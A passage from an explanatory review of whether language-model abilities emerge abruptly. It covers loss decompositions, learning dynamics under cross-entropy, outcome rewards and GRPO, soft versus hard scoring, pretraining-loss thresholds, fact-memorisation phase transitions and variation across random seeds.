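A further term corrects for curvature. Adding up these changes over training gives a separate loss curve for every pair of example and direction.

The researchers chose directions in which the loss surface curved most sharply at successive checkpoints (saved copies of the network). They dropped any direction along which the average loss rose during training. For each remaining direction, they grouped the examples whose curves had similar shapes and timing, assuming that these examples rely on the same skill.

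They first trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add two three-digit numbers. Grouping the answer's digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them largely by position, but did not pick out the digits that required a carry. In the best group, 51% of the digits involved a carry, little better than chance because about half of all random sums carry into a given place. With POLCA, the best group reached 97%. Kangaslahti and colleagues also looked for changes after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, and counted these "hidden breakthroughs" in 36% of the POLCA groups and none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

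The researchers trained a second transformer, with 40 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens that fitted a simple grammatical label. One group consisted of the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its loss along one direction changed suddenly, while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth.

The result on carrying is good evidence that a smooth curve can hide a distinct skill, but weaker evidence that the network learned the skill suddenly. The method places a breakthrough wherever a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The 36% figure therefore reflects only when the changes happened, and the evidence of how steep they were comes from the plotted curves.

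The results also depend on the choice of directions. With random directions, the best group still contained 90% carries, but only 3% of groups had hidden breakthroughs. A sudden change along one direction doesn't necessarily produce a sudden ability, because movement along other directions can offset it. The network's actual loss on these groups changed more smoothly, so a test of its answers might have shown no jump. Both networks were small, and Kangaslahti and colleagues warn that the method needs frequent checkpoints, which may be impractical for large models.

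### Whether networks improve on many skills at once

A network might instead improve a little on thousands of skills at the same time, which would also produce a smooth overall loss. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares two simple models that show how either pattern can arise from training on a soft loss, in this case the squared error.

In the first model, each skill has a single weight, which moves towards its target at a rate proportional to the distance left. Every skill starts improving immediately. In the second, the strength of a skill is the product of two weights in successive layers, and each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other. Both start out tiny, so almost nothing happens at first. As they grow, they speed each other up, and the network learns the skill quickly:

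one layer: strength = 1 − e^(−ft)

two layers: strength = 1 / (1 + (1/s − 1) × e^(−2ft))

Here f is how often predictions need the skill, t is training time, s is the starting strength, and a strength of 1 means full mastery. Suppose s = 0.001 and one skill is needed a tenth as often as another. When the one-layer model has learned the common skill to 99%, it has learned the rare one to 37%. The two-layer model has learned the rare skill to only 0.3% by the time it has learned the common one to 99%. Real language models have many layers, which makes learning in sequence plausible, but the effect depends on the starting weights. If one layer's weights start out much larger than the other's, learning is more like the one-layer case.

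Limited capacity can also determine whether a model improves on skills one by one. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) works out how a model of a given size should divide its capacity among skills to minimise the loss. When skills are easy to represent, a larger model mainly masters more of them, as in the quantization model. When skills are hard to represent, most of the extra capacity goes into refining a few of the most common ones, which improve gradually. The loss follows a power law in both cases. Brill tested the mathematics with a nearest-neighbour method on simulated data, so it remains unclear which case applies to language models.

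A network can also store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), when there was little overlap, the loss came from features the network had not learned. When the overlap was strong, the network represented every feature at least partly, so missing features could not explain the loss, but it was still nearly a power law in model size. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) similarly finds that mixing features makes a network learn them collectively.

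To tell the two pictures apart, researchers need to measure the soft loss on individual items, at closely spaced checkpoints or model sizes, and in several runs with different seeds (the random numbers that fix each run's starting weights and data order). If networks learn skills whole, the losses on items that need the same skill should stay flat and then fall together over a narrow interval. Near the threshold, some runs should have the skill and others should not. If networks improve on many skills at once, the loss on each item should decline over a broad range, and runs of the same size should have similar, intermediate losses.

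For this reason, Michaud and colleagues suggested repeating runs with different seeds. Researchers would have to look at the runs separately, because averaging runs that jump at different points produces another smooth curve.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran part of this test in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained language models with 290 million to 6 billion parameters, in more than 100 runs, and tracked the loss on individual tokens of held-out text. The loss on a token typically stayed high, fell over a limited stretch of training and then levelled off. In the examples they compared across three seeds, the loss on a given token fell at about the same time in each run, so those drops are unlikely to be noise. The timing differed from token to token. Wang and colleagues could closely reconstruct the slope of the overall loss curve using only the distribution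 of those times and one typical shape for the drop.

These findings suggest that models learn different things at different times rather than improving on everything at once, but they do not establish that the drops in loss are true steps. Wang and colleagues fitted each token's loss with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that can be steep or shallow, and they do not claim that it describes the exact dynamics. Fitting a single sigmoid to each token also hides any smaller drops before or after the main one. Minniti and colleagues caution that a sudden drop on a task does not show that the model has learned a single skill, because learning several partial skills at once could produce the same drop.

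### Emergence and internal mechanisms

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, take their stricter test of emergence from complex systems research, where emergence means that a simpler description of a system becomes possible. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and total mass to predict how it flows, without tracking every molecule. For a language model, the equivalent would be a small set of internal variables that predict its behaviour without referring to individual weights and activations. A performance curve, whether smooth or abrupt, cannot show that such variables exist.

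On this view, abruptness is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. The description of water as a fluid does not depend on any sudden change. A computer program may fail completely until a programmer adds the final control loop, and then work perfectly, but Krakauer and colleagues would not call that jump in performance emergence. They add that language models absorb enormous amounts of structured information from text, so training may in effect have programmed an ability that appears to be new.

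One of Krakauer and colleagues' candidate cases involves no increase in scale. A transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. They are cautious even about this case, because another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to predict moves. They find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on convolutional networks more persuasive. In that work, a peak in the loss coincided with a change in the statistical structure of the weights.

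Neither the quantization model nor POLCA meets this standard yet. Michaud and colleagues say that their groups of tokens give examples of skills but do not show how the network carries them out. Kangaslahti and colleagues tie their groups to directions in weight space, which is closer to a mechanism, but they do not work out what the network computes along those directions.

The standard is also stricter than the dispute over scoring requires. A jump in the soft loss is enough to show that the hard score is not the whole cause, even if nobody has found the mechanism. Someone who claims that the network has reorganised internally needs to identify a mechanism, because a sharp fall in the loss could also come from several small changes at the same time.

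## The view that abruptness depends on what is optimised

A sudden gain in ability has at least three possible sources. The network may change abruptly inside, for example by learning a skill in one step. A score may not show progress, as with exact match on long answers. Reinforcement learning can also cause a jump, because a model that learns from its own attempts has to produce a correct answer before training can make that answer more likely. The model may therefore improve very little for a long time and then quickly.

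This search by trial and error has become more important since GPT-3, which learned only from text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift towards following training on text with large amounts of reinforcement learning. OpenAI used this approach to produce o1, o3 and GPT-5. Developers often use an outcome reward for mathematics and programming problems.

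According to the third view of emergence, training on a hard outcome like this produces longer plateaus and sharper rises than training on the logarithm of the same pass rate. Testing this claim requires retraining models rather than rescoring existing ones.

### One problem and one parameter

Suppose a model has to solve a single problem and has a single adjustable parameter, θ. The sigmoid function turns θ into a pass rate p:

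p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0 the pass rate is one half, and at θ = −9.2 it is about one in 10,000. The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), so when the model almost always fails, even a sizeable change in θ barely affects the pass rate.

The expected hard loss of a sampled answer is 1 − p, so minimising it means maximising p. Minimising cross-entropy on the correct answer means maximising ln p. Gradient ascent moves θ at a rate equal to the slope of whichever quantity it maximises. With t for training time and a step size of 1, this gives:

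training on p: dθ/dt = p(1 − p)

training on ln p: dθ/dt = 1 − p

Multiplying each rate by the slope of the sigmoid gives the speed at which the pass rate itself rises:

training on p: dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

training on ln p: dp/dt = p(1 − p)²

At a pass rate of one in 10,000, training on ln p is therefore 10,000 times as fast. The first equation has an extra factor of p because, with an outcome reward, only correct attempts push θ upwards, and they make up a fraction p of all attempts. The logarithm cancels this factor because the slope of ln p is the slope of p divided by p. As *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, dividing by p gives more weight to problems that the model rarely solves.

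While p is small, 1 − p is close to 1 and the growth is easy to describe. Training on ln p makes the pass rate grow exponentially, doubling every 0.69 time units. Training on p makes it grow hyperbolically:

p = p₀ / (1 − p₀t)

If the starting pass rate p₀ is one in 10,000, the first doubling takes 5,000 time units, the second 2,500 and the third 1,250. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so most of the improvement comes at the very end.

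In this example the logarithm changes how fast the model learns but not what it learns. The same is true of a network with billions of weights if it trains on one problem with exact gradients and very small steps. The gradient of ln p is the gradient of p divided by p, so both point in the same direction and the network passes through the same series of weights. A graph of any internal quantity against the pass rate would look identical under the two objectives. With several problems, the two objectives can produce different networks, because dividing each problem's gradient by its own pass rate changes the problems' relative contributions to the total gradient.

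### How GRPO compares

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, falls between these two objectives. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

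A reward that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). This is small when success is rare, so dividing by it gives a rare success more influence. For a grader that makes no mistakes, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this equation:

dp/dt = −η p^(3/2) (1 − p)^(3/2)

Here η is the step size. The minus sign appears because p in their equation is the probability of a bad answer, which falls as the model learns. Exchanging p and 1 − p leaves the product unchanged, so if p is the pass rate and the step size is 1, the equation becomes:

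GRPO: dp/dt = p^(3/2) (1 − p)^(3/2)

The table gives the time needed to raise the pass rate from one in 10,000 to one half. These times come from solving the three equations, not from measurements, and assume the same step size throughout.

| Change in pass rate | Training on p | GRPO | Training on ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 9,005 | 137 | 2.3 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 905 | 43 | 2.3 |
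| 0.01 to 0.1 | 95 | 14 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 13 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Whole rise | 10,017 | 200 | 10.2 |
| Share of the time spent above 0.1 | 0.13% | 2.7% | 30% |

A model trained on p would spend more than 99.8% of the time with a pass rate below 10%, then reach 50% almost at once. Starting from a pass rate ten times lower would make this plateau about ten times as long. It would make GRPO's plateau about three times as long and add only 2.3 time units when training on ln p.

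Training on the logarithm shortens the plateau in accuracy but does not remove it. The pass rate is still below 1% for the first 45% of the time, but cross-entropy starts falling immediately, by about 1 per time unit.

When a model is trained on p, cross-entropy also has a plateau. Halfway through the 10,017 time units, the pass rate has only doubled, and the cross-entropy on the answer has fallen from 9.2 to 8.5. In the last tenth of the time, the cross-entropy falls from 6.9 to 0.7. Rescoring with a soft loss would not remove this abrupt change, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain it.

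Stopping at a pass rate of one half is arbitrary, but stopping later strengthens the contrast. The two objectives differ mainly while success is rare, so going on to 99% takes a similar time with either. It takes another 108 time units when training on p and another 103 when training on ln p. The share of time spent above a 10% pass rate is then 1.2% for p and 94% for ln p.

### A signal at every token

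Another advantage of cross-entropy is that a model can learn the fifth step of a worked solution even if it would have made a mistake in the second, because the loss scores each token given the correct earlier tokens. An outcome reward depends only on how the model's whole attempt ends.

For example, suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all ten right with probability 0.4^10, or about once in 9,500 tries. The model can do every step fairly often, yet nearly all its attempts receive a reward of 0.

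If each step has its own parameter, training on cross-entropy initially raises each parameter at a rate of 0.6, the probability of getting that step wrong. Training on the outcome reward multiplies this rate by the probability that all ten steps succeed, reducing it to about 0.00006. For the whole problem to succeed half the time, each step must succeed about 93% of the time. Reaching that level takes about 3,200 time units with the outcome reward and 16 with cross-entropy. The overall pass rate is above 10% for only 1.3% of that training time with the outcome reward, compared with 70% with cross-entropy.

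These token losses add up to −ln of the probability of the whole written solution, but taking the logarithm doesn't supply the correct steps. With a worked solution, the program can look up the probability of every correct token and calculate the gradient straight away. Without one, it has to wait until the model succeeds by itself, even if the objective is to maximise ln p.

Worked solutions also have a drawback, because cross-entropy raises the probability of one particular wording, while an outcome reward is 1 for any attempt that ends correctly. If a problem has 100 different correct solutions and the model gives each a probability of 0.0001, its pass rate is 1%. With the outcome reward, the one-parameter model would then need 108 time units, not 10,017, to reach one half.

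The format of the question also matters. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time. From there, training on p would raise the pass rate to one half in 4.9 time units, and training on ln p would do so in 1.8, so neither objective produces much of a plateau. The outcome reward would also reinforce any bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

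### When every sample fails

The derivation assumes that training uses the exact gradient. In reinforcement learning, the gradient is estimated from a limited number of answers, and a problem adds nothing to the estimate if every answer to it fails. If a model has a pass rate of one in 10,000 and writes 16 answers at a time, only about one group in 625 will contain a correct answer.

GRPO's plateau is longer with small groups than the table shows, because the GRPO equation assumes large groups. When successes are rare, a small group that contains a success usually contains only one, so the standard deviation within that group depends on the group's size and not on p. With groups of 16, the pass rate initially rises at about 3.9p², so going from 0.0001 to 0.001 takes about 2,300 time units, compared with 137 in the table. Dividing by the standard deviation still speeds up learning, but only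 by a constant factor while successes are this rare.

In Rad and colleagues' equation, a pass rate that starts at exactly zero stays at zero. They draw the stronger conclusion that this kind of training can strengthen solutions the model already produces but cannot reliably add new ones. In practice, a language model's final layer gives every possible token a probability above zero, so the pass rate on any answer the model could write is also above zero. But it may be one in a trillion, and no practical amount of sampling would find a success.

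Chance also affects when a model improves. At a pass rate of one in 10,000, a run that samples 16 answers per step has a 37% probability of going 625 steps without a success. Runs that differ only in their random seed could therefore leave the plateau at quite different times.

Chance can also influence what a model learns. *Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* simulated twenty runs that began with the same probabilities, favouring neither of the two best actions, but random sampling led to very different final behaviour. The differences were smaller with larger batches and smaller steps, because the updates were closer to the exact gradient.

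Mistakes by the grader can lengthen the plateau further. To account for them, Rad and colleagues multiply the speed of learning by J, the share of correct answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. They also replace the standard deviation of the true result with that of the reward the grader gives.

Suppose a grader accepts all correct answers and 1% of wrong ones. J is still 0.99, but at a pass rate of one in 10,000, about 99% of the rewarded answers are wrong. These false successes raise the standard deviation from 0.01 to about 0.1. Increasing the pass rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 would then take about 900 time units instead of 137, even with large groups.

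Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code while deliberately corrupting its rewards. Accuracy rose when the grader was better than chance and fell when the grader was worse, as the sign of J predicts. This supports their equation's prediction about the direction of learning, but the exponents, which determine how long the plateau lasts, need a separate test.

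### Step size and Adam

The comparison between 10,017 and 10.2 time units depends heavily on assuming equal step sizes. Multiplying the step size by 1,000 when training on p would remove most of the difference in total time. The shares in the last row of the table would stay the same, because changing a constant step size stretches or compresses the whole curve equally, so they are better evidence that the objective affects abruptness.

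Those shares apply only to plain gradient ascent. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. With one parameter and exact, slowly changing gradients, this would cancel the factor of p almost completely. θ would then move at a constant speed under either objective, and the pass rate would be above 10% for 24% of the rise.

Sampling makes this correction incomplete. If each step uses one sampled answer, most gradients are zero and a few are close to 1, so their root mean square is roughly √p. Dividing the mean gradient, p, by √p leaves a factor of √p. If Adam's running averages cover many successes, the pass rate therefore rises at a speed of about p^(3/2) while it is small, the same as in the GRPO equation. How much the objective matters depends partly on the optimiser and the number of samples, which the comparison between p and ln p leaves out.

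### Several problems at once

Training on p makes the rise on each problem sharper than training on ln p does, but spreads the rises further apart in time. Suppose four unrelated problems, each with its own parameter, have starting pass rates of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. Training on p brings these pass rates to one half after 13, 108, 1,013 and 10,017 time units, respectively. Training on ln p takes 3.1, 5.6, 7.9 and 10.2.

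On a benchmark, a hard objective could make the overall score rise in widely separated steps. On a logarithmic time axis, those steps could blur into a gradual curve. Training on ln p would make each rise gentler but bring the rises closer together. Whether the objective makes a benchmark score jump therefore depends on how similar the problems' starting pass rates are, as well as on the shape of each problem's curve.

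A real model also uses the same weights for many problems, so learning an easy problem can help it learn a harder one (transfer). If transfer raised the hardest problem's pass rate from 0.0001 to 0.01, the time needed to reach one half would fall from 10,017 to 108. Each newly learned problem might then make the next easier to learn, and many could follow in quick succession. Interference between problems could instead lower some pass rates. Because the derivation covers only one problem, it can't be used to determine which of these effects would occur.

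The model's starting pass rate also matters. Developers usually apply outcome rewards to a model that has already learned from text, and they can choose problems that it sometimes solves. Starting from a pass rate of 10%, the model reaches 50% in 13 time units when trained on p and in 3 when trained on ln p. The case for a long plateau is strongest for problems that the model almost never solves and for which nobody can provide a worked solution.

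### Pretraining on general text

Pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, matches neither objective. It resembles training on ln p because it minimises cross-entropy and gives a signal at every token. But it raises the probability of the next token in text written by people, and its objective does not directly measure the pass rate on a test task.

Some passages contain correct sums, and training on them raises the probability of those answers. But such passages are rare, and they may contain mistakes or leave out the working. Other text also changes the same weights at the same time. A model's pass rate on new addition problems therefore depends largely on transfer, which the derivation ignores. Pretraining also doesn't train on p, because it doesn't sample answers to addition problems and reward the correct ones.

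GPT-3's jump on addition is not evidence for or against the claim about objectives, because it appeared between models of different sizes, whereas the equations describe one model during training. A hard objective can make a rise more abrupt, but progress can also stall and then jump under a soft loss, as it does in Michaud and colleagues' parity puzzles and Nam and colleagues' two-layer model.

Pretraining can still determine how abrupt later reinforcement learning looks, because it sets the starting pass rate. Suppose a small pretrained model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries and a larger one solves it once in 100. After 1,000 time units of training on p, the small model's pass rate is still about 0.01% and the larger model's is above 99%. If both had trained on ln p, the gap would never have exceeded about 56 percentage points. A graph of pass rate against model size could therefore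 show a much sharper jump after training on p, even if pretraining had improved the models gradually.

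## Whether jumps survive when the score is soft

If all-or-nothing scoring is the only cause of a jump, the jump should disappear when researchers rescore the same models with a soft loss. Sometimes it does, as when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA with the Brier score. In their survey, Berti and colleagues conclude that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others.

A jump can survive this test even if the rise is continuous. Wei accepts that accuracy might rise continuously if developers trained models at every possible size. He cares whether performance stays flat up to some size and then starts to rise, so that nobody could have predicted the rise from the flat part. By that standard, a jump survives if the soft loss also improves little or not at all before improving much faster.

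### Loss curves on six BIG-bench tasks

Wei and colleagues ran an early version of the test on LaMDA, in which cross-entropy improved on all six tasks while accuracy was still near chance. But on the three tasks that required written answers, the loss curve also had an "elbow" at the model size where errors began to fall. In his later blog post, Wei notes that the loss on modified arithmetic was only slightly smoother than the error rate, while the loss curve for transliteration from the phonetic alphabet had a large kink, which he considers hard to predict.

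These bends could be sharp or gradual, and the models are too far apart in scale to tell which. Performance stayed near chance in models with up to about 27 billion parameters. The next LaMDA model was more than twice as large and trained on more than twice as many tokens, so training it took about five times as much computation.

On the other three tasks, the models chose among fixed options, and the early improvement in loss is misleading. Cross-entropy fell for both the correct and the wrong options because the larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. A model can lower its loss this way without learning anything about the questions. The table shows three ways of guessing blindly on an exam with four options per question.

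| Probability given to a randomly chosen favourite | Accuracy | Average probability of the correct option | Cross-entropy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 25% | infinite | 1.50 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.52 | 0.83 |
| 25% (no favourite) | 25% | 25% | 1.39 | 0.75 |

Both soft losses improve as the guesser becomes less confident, although all three guessers have equally little information about the answers. Soft losses therefore need to be compared with a chance level, just as accuracy does. In LaMDA, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options eventually separated, and accuracy rose substantially over the same range of model sizes. The part of the loss that depends on distinguishing right answers from wrong ones may have changed abruptly, even though the total loss had already been falling.

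Wei and colleagues also rescored three tasks with measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit for overlap with the correct text. The jump remained under every measure. But if a model always writes its most probable token, these measures still involve a hard threshold and can jump while cross-entropy falls smoothly. This result is therefore weaker evidence against the scoring explanation than the kink in the transliteration loss.

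### A threshold in the pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) avoided the wide gaps between models by following a few models through training. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens from the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on twelve tasks. They plotted performance against the pretraining loss, the average cross-entropy on the training text.

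Performance improved from the start on eight tasks, including reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar set of Chinese exams), GSM8K (a collection of math word problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

All three model sizes followed the same curve of performance against loss. A small model trained for a long time performed like a larger one with the same loss, which helps explain why the model size at which abilities appear has changed over the years. Du and colleagues give the example of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more tokens and better-filtered text.

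Rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with the Brier score and with the average probability of the correct option tests the scoring explanation. The threshold remained under both. The Brier score was already improving before the threshold, but it was still no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving every option the same probability.

The probability of the correct option is the more persuasive of the two measures, because a blind guesser cannot raise it by becoming less confident. It also doesn't require a long string of correct tokens, so the exp(−L × loss) formula does not explain why it stayed flat. These results rule out all-or-nothing scoring as the only cause of the threshold on the two exams. Du and colleagues report no soft scores for GSM8K, where a model has to work through several steps to reach the right number, so hard scoring could hide much more progress there.

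Performance climbed gradually below the threshold, so the curve changed direction but had no sudden step. That distinction matters for the new definition that Du and colleagues propose. They call an ability emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. If guessing counts as zero, they write performance as:

performance = 0 if the loss is at or above η

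performance = f(loss) if the loss is below η

Here η is the threshold and f is any function that increases as the loss falls. The formula requires a flat stretch but not a jump, so an ability that improved very slowly after leaving chance would still qualify.

The threshold also isn't the same for every model family. Pretraining loss depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 may correspond to different levels of skill in different families. Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model on the same public text and correcting for vocabulary. Small errors in that correction would matter, because doubling a model's size lowers its loss by only about 5%.

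Du and colleagues compared their single curve of performance against loss with published results for LLaMA, and most of the points fitted. However, early in training, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suspect that smoothing in the published graphs caused the difference, but they had no checkpoints to test this. They also did not test architectures fundamentally different from the standard transformer.

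A soft score can stay flat while performance on individual questions changes. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) groups the questions in several tasks by difficulty and examines Brier scores within each group. On a test of Hindu mythology and another about combining concepts, as models got larger, they first got worse and then better at the easy questions, but first better and then worse at the hard ones. These opposite trends can cancel out and keep the average level. The threshold in an overall score may therefore mark where the trends stop cancelling out rather than where learning begins.

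### Facts that a model learns almost all at once

Two models with the same overall loss can have learned different facts, particularly if they trained on different mixtures of text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that a small change in the mixture can determine whether a model learns almost none of a set of facts or most of them.

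The researchers invented biographies for hundreds of thousands of people, giving each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, so a model could only memorise the details. They mixed the biographies with ordinary web text and trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens. They then tested the models on completing sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" and counted only exact matches.

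With a fixed mixture, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew, then rose quickly to more than 60%. Changing the mixture had a similar effect. In one experiment, models with 410 million parameters memorised almost nothing when biographies made up 30% or less of the training text, but reached 80% accuracy when the share was 40%.

The threshold remained even with longer training. Gu and colleagues extended training to 512 billion tokens, with biographies making up 20% of the data. By the end, the 70-million-parameter model had seen each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy was still near zero.

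Their explanation is that a model has limited room and uses it where it lowers the training loss most. Suppose that biographies make up a share r of the text, and that each fact accounts for a share p of the biography data. For a model with capacity M, a little extra capacity lowers the overall loss by:

if spent on biographies: r × p

if spent on web text: (1 − r) × A × α × M^(−α−1)

A and α are positive constants from the power law for web text. The value of learning more about web text falls as the model grows, while the value of storing another fact stays the same. A small model that minimises its loss should therefore store none of the biographies. Once the two values are equal, all further capacity should go to biographies until the model has stored them all.

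For example, suppose the two values become equal at a capacity of 100 million bits and the biographies take up 10 million. A model with 100 million bits would store none of them, one with 105 million would store half, and one with 110 million would store all. The cross-entropy on biographies would fall from its maximum to its minimum while the model grew by only 10%. The overall loss would have no kink at the threshold, because at that point extra capacity is worth the same in either use.

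Gu and colleagues tested this account by varying how often individual biographies appeared in the training data. The theory implies that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should be proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where M is the model's size. They measured α as 0.283 on web text, so doubling a model's size should divide that frequency by 2.43. In their experiments, doubling the size divided it by about 2.22.

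The theory also explains a strange result with 410-million-parameter models. Models trained on all 1.28 million biographies learned almost none of them, even when biographies made up as much as 30% of the training text. Discarding half the biographies while keeping their share of the text the same made each remaining one appear twice as often, and accuracy on the full set rose to 37%. Keeping 56% of the biographies gave 40%, but keeping 62.5% left accuracy at almost zero.

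Most of these experiments used exact match, so on their own they wouldn't rule out the scoring explanation. But Gu and colleagues report the same transitions in validation loss, the cross-entropy on text held out from training. This agrees with their theory, which concerns the loss itself rather than a hard score.

Such clean thresholds may be rare in practice. Facts in real text differ in how often they appear and how hard they are to learn, so models would pass the thresholds for different facts at different sizes, and scores on a broad test of knowledge could improve gradually. Gu and colleagues were also unable to repeat every experiment with several seeds. This is a serious gap near a threshold, where models of the same size can end up with very different abilities.

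### Hundreds of runs at the same size

Developers usually train one model at each size, so a scaling curve cannot show how much of a jump is due to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch, with 200 seeds per size on addition and 250 on counting. The addition models were trained on numbers with up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. They produced their answers in reverse order, with markers to help align the digits.

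At many sizes, some networks could handle the longer sums and others mostly failed, with few in between. As the networks grew, a larger share of runs succeeded. The table illustrates this with invented figures, in which a successful run scores 80% and a failed one scores zero.

| Network | Share of runs that succeed | Average accuracy | Most common accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 8% | 0% |
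| Second | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| Third | 60% | 48% | 80% |
| Largest | 90% | 72% | 80% |

The average rises steadily, but a researcher who trained one network at each size would never see a score of 24% or 48%. The four scores would have a 71% chance of showing a single clean jump from zero to 80%, at any of the three steps in size, and a 25% chance of falling at least once as the networks grew.

On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that one seed produced a curve with a sudden breakthrough and another produced a curve with nearly linear improvement, with the same data and settings. Models of different sizes don't have comparable starting weights even when they share a seed, so each curve is in effect a series of independent draws.

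To check whether exact match had created the clusters, they devised a soft score for addition. For each sum they took the cross-entropy of every token in the correct answer and kept the largest value, then averaged these values over the test:

error = average over sums of the largest −ln p in the answer

Here p is the probability of a correct token, given the correct tokens before it. This score resembles exact match because a low probability on one token is enough to give the whole answer a low score, but it changes continuously with the probabilities. The networks still formed two clusters under this score, which has no threshold that could have produced them.

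The researchers then looked for the same pattern in language models. Training a large model from scratch 80 times would be too expensive, so they took the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, randomized the weights of its final attention layer and output layer, and continued training the whole model. They trained on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, repeating the process 80 times for each mixture.

When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most runs scored close to zero. At 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, and above 20%, every run scored around or above the level of guessing. With 1.5 billion parameters, all the runs were in the upper group at 10%. The two groups also appeared in cross-entropy, and a statistical test on the 0.5-billion-parameter runs at 10% rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). The loss on ordinary training text showed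 only one cluster across the 80 runs.

These runs are weaker evidence about knowledge than about format. A model that always answers "A" would score about 25% on MMLU, so a model that scores near zero is failing to give a valid option. The two groups differed mainly in whether a run had relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions. The runs also shared almost all their starting weights, so they cannot show how much 80 separately pretrained models would differ.

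Learning the multiple-choice format probably doesn't fully explain the MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found. Their models improved from the start on a reading comprehension test with similar multiple-choice prompts. They attribute the difference to MMLU's harder questions.

In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small language models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both a rule based on grammatical structure and one based on word order, and the test sentences showed which rule a model had learned. With six layers, most of the 80 runs applied the grammatical rule and scored 100%, while some consistently applied the word-order rule and scored zero. Cross-entropy again showed two clusters. With three layers, the runs formed a single group around 70%, which suggests that the smaller networks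 had not learned either rule properly.

### Why the seed results correct both sides

The two clusters are evidence against the claim that a suitable soft score will always turn a jump into smooth progress. If a series of single runs crosses from one cluster to the other, the soft loss jumps too. The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues also predicts this pattern near the point where networks learn a skill.

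The same results suggest that an ability can become possible at a smaller size than the one where the score jumps. On addition, successful runs first appeared in networks with two attention heads per layer in one series and three layers in the other, though most runs at those sizes still failed. The most common score jumped only in larger networks, after the chance of success had been rising gradually. A single failed run therefore doesn't show that a model is too small to learn the task.

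Ruling out an ability takes many runs. If 10% of runs succeed, a researcher who trains ten networks has a 35% chance of seeing only failures, and would need 29 for a 95% chance of at least one success. No developer trains its largest models that many times. The plain-language summary on the ICML conference page for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* therefore warns against relying on one model to judge what a given size can do.

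Some abruptness remains even in the statistics for all the runs. On addition, no two-layer runs succeeded, but a distinct group of three-layer runs did. One-layer networks of every width failed on the longer sums, although they were perfect on sums of the lengths they were trained on. So the ability did require a minimum size, but that size was smaller than the one at which a typical scaling curve jumps. It is unclear whether GPT-3's jump on three-digit addition works the same way, because OpenAI published only one model per size.

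### Attention patterns and sudden predictions

Random timing during training can also leave some runs with an ability at the end and others without it. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when this happens in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size.

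In one task, the model saw a string of digits followed by all but the last digit of the same string, and had to supply the missing digit. The researchers looked for the first checkpoint at which the model ranked the correct token first. Larger models reached this point earlier on average, but the timing varied greatly between seeds. Some of the smaller models never reached it, but all ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million.

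Baherwani and colleagues also tracked the probability of the correct token. It stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive checkpoints, usually 1,000 training steps apart. They saw the same pattern on three other tasks, which involved repeating a phrase, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people had received something.

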